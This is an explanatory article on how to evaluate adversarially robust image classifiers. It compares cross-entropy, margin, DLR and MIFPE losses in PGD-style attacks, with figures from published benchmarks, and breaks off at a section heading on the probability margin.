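# How strong attacks beyond cross-entropy should be when testing robust image classifiers

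## What a robustness test measures and how the standard gradient attack works

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered so slightly that a person would still see the same object, but the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences since they first described the effect in 2013, and most later failed against better attacks. The credibility of a robustness claim therefore depends heavily on the attack used to test it. The usual attack changes the image to raise the classifier's cross-entropy loss, which training lowers. Other attacks target different quantities inside the network or at its output, and sometimes find errors that the usual attack misses.

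### From pixels to a decision

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The values between the input and the output are the network's intermediate features. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, describe a standard classifier as a feature extractor, meaning every layer except the last, followed by a linear readout that produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, written $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, and the classifier picks the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns them into output probabilities:

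$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities are positive, sum to one and keep the order of the logits. If $y$ is the true class and $p_y$ is its probability, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$. The loss is about 0.1 when $p_y$ is 0.9, about 2.3 when $p_y$ is 0.1, and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss, whereas an attack keeps the network fixed and adjusts the image to increase it.

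### What the attacker may know and change

A robustness claim needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. In most tests of image classifiers, the attacker wants the network to predict any wrong class and has white-box access, or complete knowledge of the network and its parameters. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) justify assuming white-box access by citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a designer should not count on keeping the method secret. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

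The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change the image. The most common limit uses the maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the customary budget is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker may change all of them at once, each by up to 8 levels. For ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the customary budget is 4/255. Some tests instead limit the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels.

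The budget should be small enough that the true class stays the same. With a budget of half the colour scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey rectangle, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, since a real attacker might rotate the image or change far more of it. They defend the practice by arguing that a classifier which fails under this narrow threat model will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

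### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the fraction of images that the classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation. In symbols, for $n$ test images $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_k z_k(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\right]$$

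Computing this number exactly means accounting for every allowed perturbation, which is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly.

A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at that image, because anyone can check that the altered image lies within the budget and is misclassified. When an attack fails, Zimmermann and colleagues point out, the classifier may be robust at that image, or the attack may be too weak to find an adversarial example that exists. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Truly robust images survive every attack, and some fragile images may survive too, so the measured robust accuracy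 can only equal or exceed the true value.

An attack has to search for perturbations that cause errors, because even a large number of random trials can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a single failure.

Certification methods bound the true value from below by proving that no adversarial example exists around particular images. For one network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the original paper reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lowered that to 93.96% with stronger attacks. The network also had a proven lower bound of 93.32%, which leaves a gap of 0.64 percentage points in which the true value must lie.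 Such a small gap is unusual. Certified bounds are often far below the true value, especially for networks that were not trained for certification, and most published claims rely only on upper bounds from attacks.

### Projected gradient descent

Misclassification is a yes-or-no event, and a tiny change to the image usually leaves it as it was, so it offers no slope to climb. Attacks therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the event. The standard choice is cross-entropy and the standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made common. For an image $x$ with true class $y$, one iteration is

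$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ the return to the permitted region. (The word "descent" survives because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

The attack begins at a random point inside the budget. Suppose the random start moves the red value from 100 to 105. One forward pass through the network gives the loss, and one backward pass gives the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small increase in each of the 3,072 values. PGD keeps only the sign of each entry. Under the maximum norm, this is the best use of a small step. If $g$ is the gradient and no value may move by more than $\alpha$, the predicted gain $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ is largest when every $\delta_i$ equals $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. Mądry and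 colleagues used steps of 2 levels on CIFAR-10. If the sign at the red value is positive, the value goes to 107, and a second positive sign takes it to 109. That is outside the permitted range, so the projection sets it back to 108. Under this norm, the projection simply clips each value to both the budget and the range of valid colours.

The run ends after a fixed number of steps. Its result depends on where it began, so a careful tester repeats it from new random points. These repetitions are called restarts, and an image counts as robust only if all the runs fail.

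The simplest relative of PGD is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full size $\epsilon$ from the original image. Mądry and colleagues compared the two on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on PGD examples, a defence known as adversarial training. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. On their MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, they varied the restarts as well:

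| Steps per run | Runs | Gradient steps per image, at most | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

All the rows are for the same network, and a paper that reported only the first row would have overstated the network's robustness by at least 3.9 points.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher maxima, and proposed PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary. The experiment supports a narrower claim because it measured only how high cross-entropy gets, and the network may misclassify a perturbed image with lower cross-entropy while correctly classifying one with higher cross-entropy.

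### Auto-PGD

PGD needs a step size, and a poor choice weakens the attack. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so a run of 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than a much shorter one. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) sets the step sizes automatically, so the user chooses only the number of iterations.

APGD starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, large enough to move a value from one end of its permitted range to the other. It adds momentum by mixing each new move with the previous one, in proportions of 0.75 and 0.25. It may halve the step at fixed checkpoints, which get closer together towards the end of the run. In a run of 100 iterations, they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step stayed the same at the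 last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far, so the early iterations explore the whole region and the later ones search more finely around the best point found.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD, all maximising cross-entropy, on 43 networks trained for robustness in the maximum norm. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions were defences that disturb the gradient, where an extreme fixed step size worked better.

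### Targeted and untargeted runs

The attack described so far is untargeted. It pushes the image away from its true class, and any other class counts as a success. A targeted attack picks one wrong class and pushes the image towards it. A multi-targeted attack repeats this for several wrong classes, and the image counts as broken if any run produces an error.

Targeted attacks often work better than untargeted ones in practice, although the untargeted task is easier in theory because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Carlini and colleagues explain that many untargeted attacks lower confidence in the right answer while targeted ones raise confidence in a particular wrong answer, and the two searches can take different paths. In Croce and Hein's comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, APGD with nine targets gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted APGD in 35 of 36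 cases. The targeted version used nine runs and the untargeted version five, so extra computation may explain some of the targeted version's advantage. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines gradient masking as occurring when the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, so an attack that uses another loss or searches without gradients may succeed where an attack that follows this gradient fails.

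Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack partly as an answer to this problem. It is a fixed set of four attacks with settings that the user does not tune:

- untargeted APGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 iterations;
- targeted APGD on the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, a margin between two classes divided by another logit difference, with 100 iterations for each of nine target classes;
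- the targeted version of FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, again with nine targets and 100 iterations each;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

On CIFAR-10 the nine targets cover every wrong class. On datasets with more classes they are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust if all four fail. On a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, the four attacks run separately left robust accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%. Together they left 44.04%, because they did not all break the same images.

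RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues set up, is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its maintainers run the test themselves, with the same budget for every network on a given dataset and norm. They exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, those whose output varies at random, and those that solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because these features can defeat standard attacks without adding much robustness. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence being tested, and a separate column shows the lowest robust accuracy from any evaluation. AutoAttack therefore provides a common baseline, but its figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. It is still in ordinary use. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to measure robustness.

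### Loss, optimiser and computation

The strength of a gradient attack depends on the loss it maximises, the optimiser it uses, and the amount of computation allowed. Published comparisons often vary several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell why one attack beat another.

Croce and Hein's experiments partly separate the effect of the loss from that of the optimiser. Averaged over their 43 networks, the strongest ordinary PGD setting on cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 54.84%. Replacing the optimiser with APGD lowered this to 54.00%, and then replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%. The loss mattered far more than the optimiser on these defences, although results varied widely between networks. Cross-entropy was only a few points behind the best attack on many networks, but 89 points behind on one.

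Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, give timings for a more recent CIFAR-10 network at the 8/255 budget. Untargeted APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 70.28% in 272 seconds. With DLR, it reduced accuracy to 68.23% and took almost the same time, 276 seconds. Targeted APGD reduced accuracy to 67.29%, about one point lower, but took 1,938 seconds.

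To compare the computation that attacks use fairly, researchers usually count queries, which do not depend on the hardware. A query is a single forward or backward pass through the network, so one PGD step takes two. The threat model sets a perturbation budget but does not limit computation in the same way. Carlini and colleagues observe that few realistic situations would let an attacker run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

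### Where in the network an attack can act

With white-box access, an attacker can compute the gradient of almost any quantity in the network with respect to the pixels. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the network assigns to the true class, and it rises as that probability falls. A margin loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, so it is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image.

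A matching attack uses more of the output by changing an image until its whole vector of logits or probabilities resembles that of a guide image from another class. An attacker can also match the guide's intermediate features, or otherwise disturb the features the last layer uses to compute its scores.

The boundaries between these levels are loose. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) take the margin between two probabilities instead of two logits. Every softmax probability depends on every logit, so their margin depends on the whole output vector. They also class the use of intermediate layers as an attack strategy, not a loss function. At every level, a perturbation succeeds only if it stays within the budget and the network's final answer is wrong, however much it changes the features or raises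 the loss.

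## Why maximising cross-entropy can miss adversarial examples

Raising cross-entropy usually brings an image closer to misclassification, because as the true class loses probability, a wrong class tends to overtake it. However, the loss can also rise a lot while every wrong class remains less probable than the true one, so an attack that maximises it may end at an image that the network still classifies correctly. A separate numerical problem arises when the network is so confident that rounding erases part or all of the gradient.

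### How cross-entropy spreads its push

In terms of the logits, the loss for an image with true class $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

The derivative of cross-entropy is negative for the true class's logit and positive for every other logit, so raising the loss means lowering the true logit and raising all the others. Suppose a ten-class network gives a probability of 0.70 to the true class, 0.10 to the runner-up and 0.025 to each of the remaining eight. The derivative is then −0.30 for the true logit, +0.10 for the runner-up's and +0.20 in total for the other eight, so two thirds of the upward push goes to classes that are far from having the highest logit.

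An attacker can change the logits only through the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

Each difference $z_i - z_y$ is the lead of one wrong class over the true class, and the attack succeeds when any lead is positive. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of all nine leads, which can conflict. Suppose that brightening one pixel increases the runner-up's lead at a rate of 1 and reduces each of the other eight leads at a rate of 0.6. If the runner-up has a weight of 0.10 and the other eight have a total weight of 0.20, the weighted sum is $0.10 \times 1 - 0.20 \times 0.6 = -0.02$. PGD uses only the sign, so it darkens the pixel by a full step, although brightening it would have increased the runner-up's lead.

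This conflict does not arise with two classes, because the sum has a single term and the loss rises exactly when the only wrong class's lead over the true class rises. With more classes, the conflict matters least when one wrong class holds nearly all the probability not assigned to the true class.

### A ten-class counterexample

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, shows with a small example that even a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy can miss an error. The example first appeared in an earlier paper, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Suppose that the perturbation budget allows two altered versions of an image, with these output probabilities:

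| Version | True class | Second class | Each of the other eight | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.21 | correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | wrong |

An attack that finds the higher loss chooses version A, and the tester counts the network as robust at this image even though version B is an adversarial example. (Softmax never produces an exact zero, but tiny positive values would leave the comparison unchanged.)

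Robey states the example for any number of classes $K$ and a small shift in probability $\epsilon$ (not the perturbation budget). Version A is $(1/K+\epsilon,\ 1/K-\epsilon,\ 1/K, \dots, 1/K)$ and version B is $(0.5-\epsilon,\ 0.5+\epsilon,\ 0, \dots, 0)$. The table uses $K=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. As $K$ grows and $\epsilon$ shrinks, the loss of the harmless version A grows without limit, while the loss of the adversarial version B stays close to $\log 2$, or 0.69.

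If the true class has a probability above one half, no other class can match it and the prediction is correct. If its probability is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, at least one other class must have a higher probability and the prediction is wrong. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss below 0.69 therefore guarantees a correct prediction, and a loss above $\log 10$, or 2.30, guarantees an error. Between these values the prediction can be correct or wrong, and both versions in the table fall in this range. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, the range extends up to 6.91.

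Robey traces the problem to the same property that makes cross-entropy suitable for training. Every misclassified input has a loss of at least $\log 2$, so the loss divided by $\log 2$ is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 if the input is misclassified and 0 otherwise. Lowering this bound during training forces the error rate down, but raising it during an attack does not guarantee a misclassification. He proposes that the attacker maximise the margin loss instead, because its sign always shows whether the input is misclassified.

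The example proves that cross-entropy can fail as an attack objective, but it does not show how often this happens. The outputs for the two versions are hypothetical, and a real network may not produce both within the same budget. The argument also concerns the highest loss in the whole permitted region, whereas PGD takes a limited number of local steps. A tester who checks the prediction after every step will catch an error along the way, even if the loss later climbs to a point that the network classifies correctly. But conflicting directions can keep PGD far from any maximum.

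Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small standard architecture, on CIFAR-10 with each of four existing defences and tested it at the 8/255 budget. At the best checkpoint of each training run, robust accuracy under PGD with 40 steps was between 42.66% and 48.41%. It was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower under an attack on the margin that took 10 steps towards each wrong class. The margin attack used about 90 steps, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. It was also not always stronger. At the final checkpoint of the network trained on PGD examples, robust accuracy was 39.45% under PGD and 40.21% under the margin attack.

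### When confidence erases the gradient

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, in which the next number above 1 is about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ away. If the software adds something much smaller than that to 1, the result is still 1. Suppose that the true class leads each of the nine others by 20. Its probability is

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-20}}$$

The second term in the denominator is about $1.9\times10^{-8}$, so the computed probability is exactly one, and the computed loss and the true class's gradient term, $p_y - 1$, are both zero. The other classes' gradient terms remain at about $2\times10^{-9}$ each, because 32-bit arithmetic can represent very small numbers when it doesn't have to add them to a much larger number.

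PGD still takes a full step in this situation, but its direction is distorted because it comes only from raising the nine wrong logits, without the part that lowers the true logit.

At still larger gaps between the top two logits, the small terms also round to zero (underflow). *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) calculates that $e^{-\Delta}$ rounds to zero once the gap $\Delta$ exceeds 16.64 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.28 in 32-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit. The whole gradient is then zero, and the attack stops moving.

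This failure occurs in published defences. Yu and Xu measured the logit gaps of a CIFAR-10 network from a defence called neural level sets and found values in the thousands, too large even for 64-bit arithmetic. PGD with cross-entropy reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.12%. The same attack reduced it to 40.07% with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which is the margin between logits and contains no exponentials. A large gap does not necessarily mean that a network is robust, because multiplying all its logits by a thousand changes none of its decisions but can make an attack on cross-entropy fail completely.

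### Rescaling the logits with MIFPE

Yu and Xu propose to keep cross-entropy and change the scale of its input. Their loss, called MIFPE for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors", is

$$L_{\text{MIFPE}}(z, y) = L_{\text{CE}}\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two highest logits and $T$ is set to 1. After the division, the gap between them is always 1. In the example with a gap of 20, the true-class probability falls from one to 0.23, and the push on the rescaled true logit is −0.77 instead of zero.

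The software has to detach $\Delta$, which means treating $\Delta$ as a fixed number when computing the gradient. Otherwise the attack would lose gradient information it needs. With two classes, for example, the rescaled gap is $\Delta/\Delta = 1$ for every image, so its gradient would be zero if $\Delta$ were not detached.

Yu and Xu compared MIFPE with cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner loss and DLR in untargeted PGD attacks of 100 steps. All four used the same momentum and the same step size, which fell steadily from $2\epsilon$ to zero. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for six of their 19 CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES and neural level sets). TRADES, YOPO and fast adversarial training are variants of adversarial training, and hypersphere embedding combines adversarial training with normalised features and weights. The last column gives the lowest figure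 from RobustBench, obtained with attack ensembles of at least 4,900 steps.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR | MIFPE | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network with extra training data | 67.96 | 66.70 | 66.78 | 65.96 | 65.87 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 | 53.74 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.08 |
| YOPO | 46.05 | 47.02 | 47.55 | 45.19 | 44.83 |
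| Fast adversarial training | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 39.77 |

MIFPE was the strongest of the four losses on every network tested. At this budget, it came within 0.6 points of the RobustBench figure on all 19 CIFAR-10 networks, using about a fiftieth of the steps. Removing the exponentials does not always help, since the Carlini-Wagner loss and DLR were both weaker than cross-entropy on the networks trained with YOPO and fast adversarial training.

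The advantage did not depend on the optimiser. On the TRADES network, plain PGD without momentum or a falling step size left 55.46% with cross-entropy and 53.42% with MIFPE. Adding both refinements lowered these figures by only 0.25 and 0.20 points. On the neural level sets network, putting MIFPE into the whole of AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy from 40.22% to 39.89%. (The captions of these two experiments appear to have the network names the wrong way round, since the figures match the opposite rows of the main comparison.)

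MIFPE did less well on MNIST. For a network from fast adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 0.3, measured robust accuracy was 86.82% with cross-entropy and 86.57% with MIFPE, but the RobustBench figure was 82.93%. Rescaling the logits therefore does little to fix whatever makes cross-entropy fail on that network.

### Choosing the scale by error analysis

Yu and Xu chose $T=1$ by experiment. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replace it with a value that the attack calculates before every step, and call the result T-MIFPE. They assume that rounding can add an error of up to a fixed size to the gradient, $2^{-23}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. The relative error is then smallest when the coefficient on the most important part of the gradient is largest. With $c = t/\Delta$ as the factor that multiplies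 the logits, the coefficient and the best $t$ depend on the phase of the attack:

| Phase | Coefficient to maximise | Value of $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, prediction still correct | $c(1-p_{(1)})$ | the peak of the coefficient |
| Untargeted, prediction already wrong | $c\,p_{(1)}$ | $\max\{1,\ \lambda\Delta/(z_{(1)}-z_y)\}$ |
| Targeted, target class not yet on top | $c(p_{(1)}-p_{\text{target}})$ | $\max\{1,\ \lambda\Delta/(z_{(1)}-z_{\text{target}})\}$ |
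| Targeted, target class on top | $c(1-p_{(1)})$ | the peak of the coefficient |

Here $p_{(1)}$ is the highest probability after rescaling and $\lambda$ is the underflow threshold. In the first and last phases, a larger $t$ increases $c$ but also pushes $p_{(1)}$ towards one, so the coefficient rises and then falls. With two classes, it peaks at about $t=1.28$, close to the value in MIFPE. With ten classes and nine equal rivals, it peaks at about $t=2.10$. In the two middle phases, the coefficient keeps growing with $t$, and the attack uses the largest scale at which the true or target class does not underflow.

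The assumption of a fixed error is only partly realistic, because rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic are roughly proportional to the numbers involved. The assumption works well for the subtraction $1-p_{(1)}$ when $p_{(1)}$ is close to one, but it overstates the effect of rounding when the probabilities are moderate.

The experiments again used untargeted PGD with 100 steps, so they tested only the first two phases. T-MIFPE improved on cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner loss and DLR on nearly every network, but hardly on MIFPE. On the large CIFAR-10 network in the table above, T-MIFPE left 65.95% and MIFPE 65.96%. Both left 53.27% on TRADES, 45.08% on YOPO and 43.57% on fast adversarial training. The largest difference on the 15 CIFAR-10 networks at this budget was 0.19 points, on a network trained with a method called MMA. That network also shows how much every one of these losses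 can miss:

| Attack on the MMA network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| DLR | 48.69% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 48.66% |
| Cross-entropy | 47.69% |
| MIFPE | 47.24% |
| T-MIFPE | 47.05% |
| AutoAttack | 39.76% |

On the two ImageNet networks, at a budget of 4/255, T-MIFPE was slightly weaker than MIFPE, with 30.08% against 30.06% and 25.72% against 25.64%.

Such small differences are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues ran every attack with one fixed random seed, so they have no estimate of how much results vary between runs. Their figures for MIFPE differ from those in the 2023 paper by as much as 0.46 points on the same network, which is more than T-MIFPE gains anywhere at the standard CIFAR-10 budget. They also report a different step-size schedule from that paper's, yet their results for cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner and DLR are identical to the earlier ones on every network both papers tested.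 If they reused those results, some columns differ in step-size schedule as well as in loss.

### Networks with small logit gaps

Ordinary adversarial training produces far smaller gaps than neural level sets. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-18 networks with and without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the gaps were most often near zero and seldom above five with adversarial training, but much larger with standard training. They used a single architecture, but Yu and Xu found similar gaps on larger networks. No gap exceeded ten on their TRADES network, and the gaps stayed below one on the network with hypersphere embedding.

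Underflow is impossible at these gaps, and rounding error is small. With a gap of five and nine equal rivals, the true class has probability 0.94, and 32-bit rounding changes $1-p_y$ by about one part in a million. With a gap of ten, the change is about one part in ten thousand. Errors this small can flip the gradient's sign only at pixels where the gradient is already almost zero.

MIFPE nevertheless helps on these networks. In the 2023 comparison, robust accuracy on the 18 CIFAR-10 networks other than neural level sets was 0.9 to 7.6 points lower under MIFPE than under cross-entropy, with a median difference of 2.6 points. The median gain over the Carlini-Wagner loss was 0.8 points. On neural level sets, where underflow was the problem, MIFPE and Carlini-Wagner differed by only 0.01 points.

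Yu and Xu attribute the gain on small-gap networks to rounding errors that grow as the image approaches the decision boundary. In a two-class calculation in 16-bit arithmetic, the relative error was smallest at a fixed gap of about 1. When they attacked the TRADES network with the gap held at various values, attack strength followed a similar curve.

Another of Yu and Xu's experiments counts against rounding error as the explanation. They repeated the attack on the TRADES network in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The robust accuracy under ordinary PGD hardly changed, and the effect of the chosen gap kept the same shape apart from the point where underflow set in. Rounding errors are about four trillion times smaller in 64-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit, so most of the failures should have disappeared if rounding had caused them. Yu and Xu conclude that extra precision does not solve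 the problem, but a simpler conclusion is that rounding was not the main problem on this network.

Rescaling the logits also changes how much weight the cross-entropy gradient puts on raising each wrong class's logit, an effect that would occur even in exact arithmetic. Suppose the true class has a logit of 8, the runner-up has 3 and eight other classes have 1. Ordinary cross-entropy puts 48% of this weight on the runner-up, and the share stays the same if the attack lowers the true logit to 3.5 and leaves the others unchanged. With MIFPE, the share rises from 16% to 87%. MIFPE therefore spreads the weight across many wrong classes while the true class is well ahead, then concentrates it on the runner-up near the boundary, where a small change could flip the prediction.

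This would explain what Yu and Xu observed on images that MIFPE broke but cross-entropy did not. Under cross-entropy, the true class's lead fell quickly in the first few steps and then stayed just above zero, while under MIFPE it fell smoothly past zero.

It may also explain why MIFPE beats the plain margin, which ignores every wrong class except the leading one. In a further test on the TRADES network, Yu and Xu forced the lowest logits to underflow so that only a chosen number of classes contributed to the gradient, and the attack grew stronger as they included more classes. The test is confounded, because they excluded classes by multiplying the logits, which also changed the weights of the remaining classes.

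Of the three networks Yu and Xu measured, the one with hypersphere embedding had the smallest gaps between its top two logits. It also showed the largest gain from MIFPE of all 18 networks, at 7.6 points. If all its logits are as close together as the top two, its probabilities are nearly uniform, like those of version A in Robey's example, and cross-entropy pushes almost equally on all nine wrong classes. The Carlini-Wagner loss, which pushes only on the leading wrong class, recovered 6.1 of the 7.6 points.

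## Attacks that maximise a margin between classes

Researchers have proposed several margin losses, which differ in the scores they compare and in how they scale the difference. These choices determine which logits each step raises or lowers, and the best choice varies between networks. A margin loss can also move an attack in an unhelpful direction, for instance one where the true class's score falls steeply but no other class overtakes it. Several newer attacks therefore use more than one loss on the same image.

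### The logit margin

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation that makes a network predict a chosen class $t$. They listed seven functions meant to be zero or negative exactly when it does. One was the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the logit of $t$, cut off at zero once $t$ takes the lead. The untargeted version for PGD needs no cut-off:

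$$L_{\text{margin}} = z_m - z_y, \qquad \nabla_x L_{\text{margin}} = \nabla_x z_m - \nabla_x z_y$$

Here $m$ is the wrong class with the highest logit. Each step raises this logit and lowers the true class's logit with equal weight, and gives the other classes no weight.

Xie and colleagues point out that the logit margin is the sum of two cross-entropy objectives. An untargeted attack maximises $-\log p_y$, and a targeted attack towards class $m$ maximises $\log p_m$. Written in logits, they add up to

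$$\left(-z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}\right) + \left(z_m - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}\right) = z_m - z_y$$

The gradients add up in the same way. The untargeted attack raises every wrong logit $z_i$ with weight $p_i$, while the targeted attack lowers every logit except $z_m$ with weight $p_i$. These weights cancel for every class other than $y$ and $m$, leaving a total weight of $p_m + (1-p_m) = 1$ on $z_m$ and $(p_y-1) - p_y = -1$ on $z_y$.

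The logit margin contains no exponentials, so its gradient does not vanish when the network is very confident. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports testing this on two small CIFAR-10 networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no fixed perturbation budget, succeeded on every image when its objective used logits. When the objective used softmax probabilities or cross-entropy, the success rate fell to 93.41% on the network trained with a penalty on large weights and to 88.62% on the one trained without it.

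### The difference of logits ratio

Croce and Hein divide the margin by another difference between logits. Let $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the logits in descending order. The untargeted and targeted DLR losses are

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{z_m - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}, \qquad L_{\text{DLR},t} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

Adding a constant to all the logits, or multiplying them by a positive constant, leaves both losses unchanged. The targeted version needs a different denominator because the target may have the third-largest logit. With the untargeted denominator, the fraction would equal −1 while the true class had the largest logit and the target the third-largest, so its gradient would be zero.

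Insensitivity to scale is an advantage over cross-entropy, but less of one over the logit margin. Multiplying all the logits by a thousand multiplies the logit margin's gradient by a thousand and leaves its signs unchanged, so PGD takes the same steps. The practical difference between DLR and the logit margin is that DLR's denominator also changes with the image. While the prediction is correct, $z_{(1)}$ is the true logit. With $D = z_y - z_{(3)}$, the derivatives are

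$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DLR}}}{\partial z_m} = \frac{1}{D}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{DLR}}}{\partial z_y} = -\frac{z_m - z_{(3)}}{D^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{DLR}}}{\partial z_{(3)}} = -\frac{z_y - z_m}{D^2}$$

DLR therefore lowers the third-highest logit as well as the true one, although lowering the third does not help the runner-up overtake the true class. The share of the downward push that goes to the third logit grows with the true class's lead. At the decision boundary that share is zero, and DLR pushes in the same direction as the logit margin.

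### The probability margin

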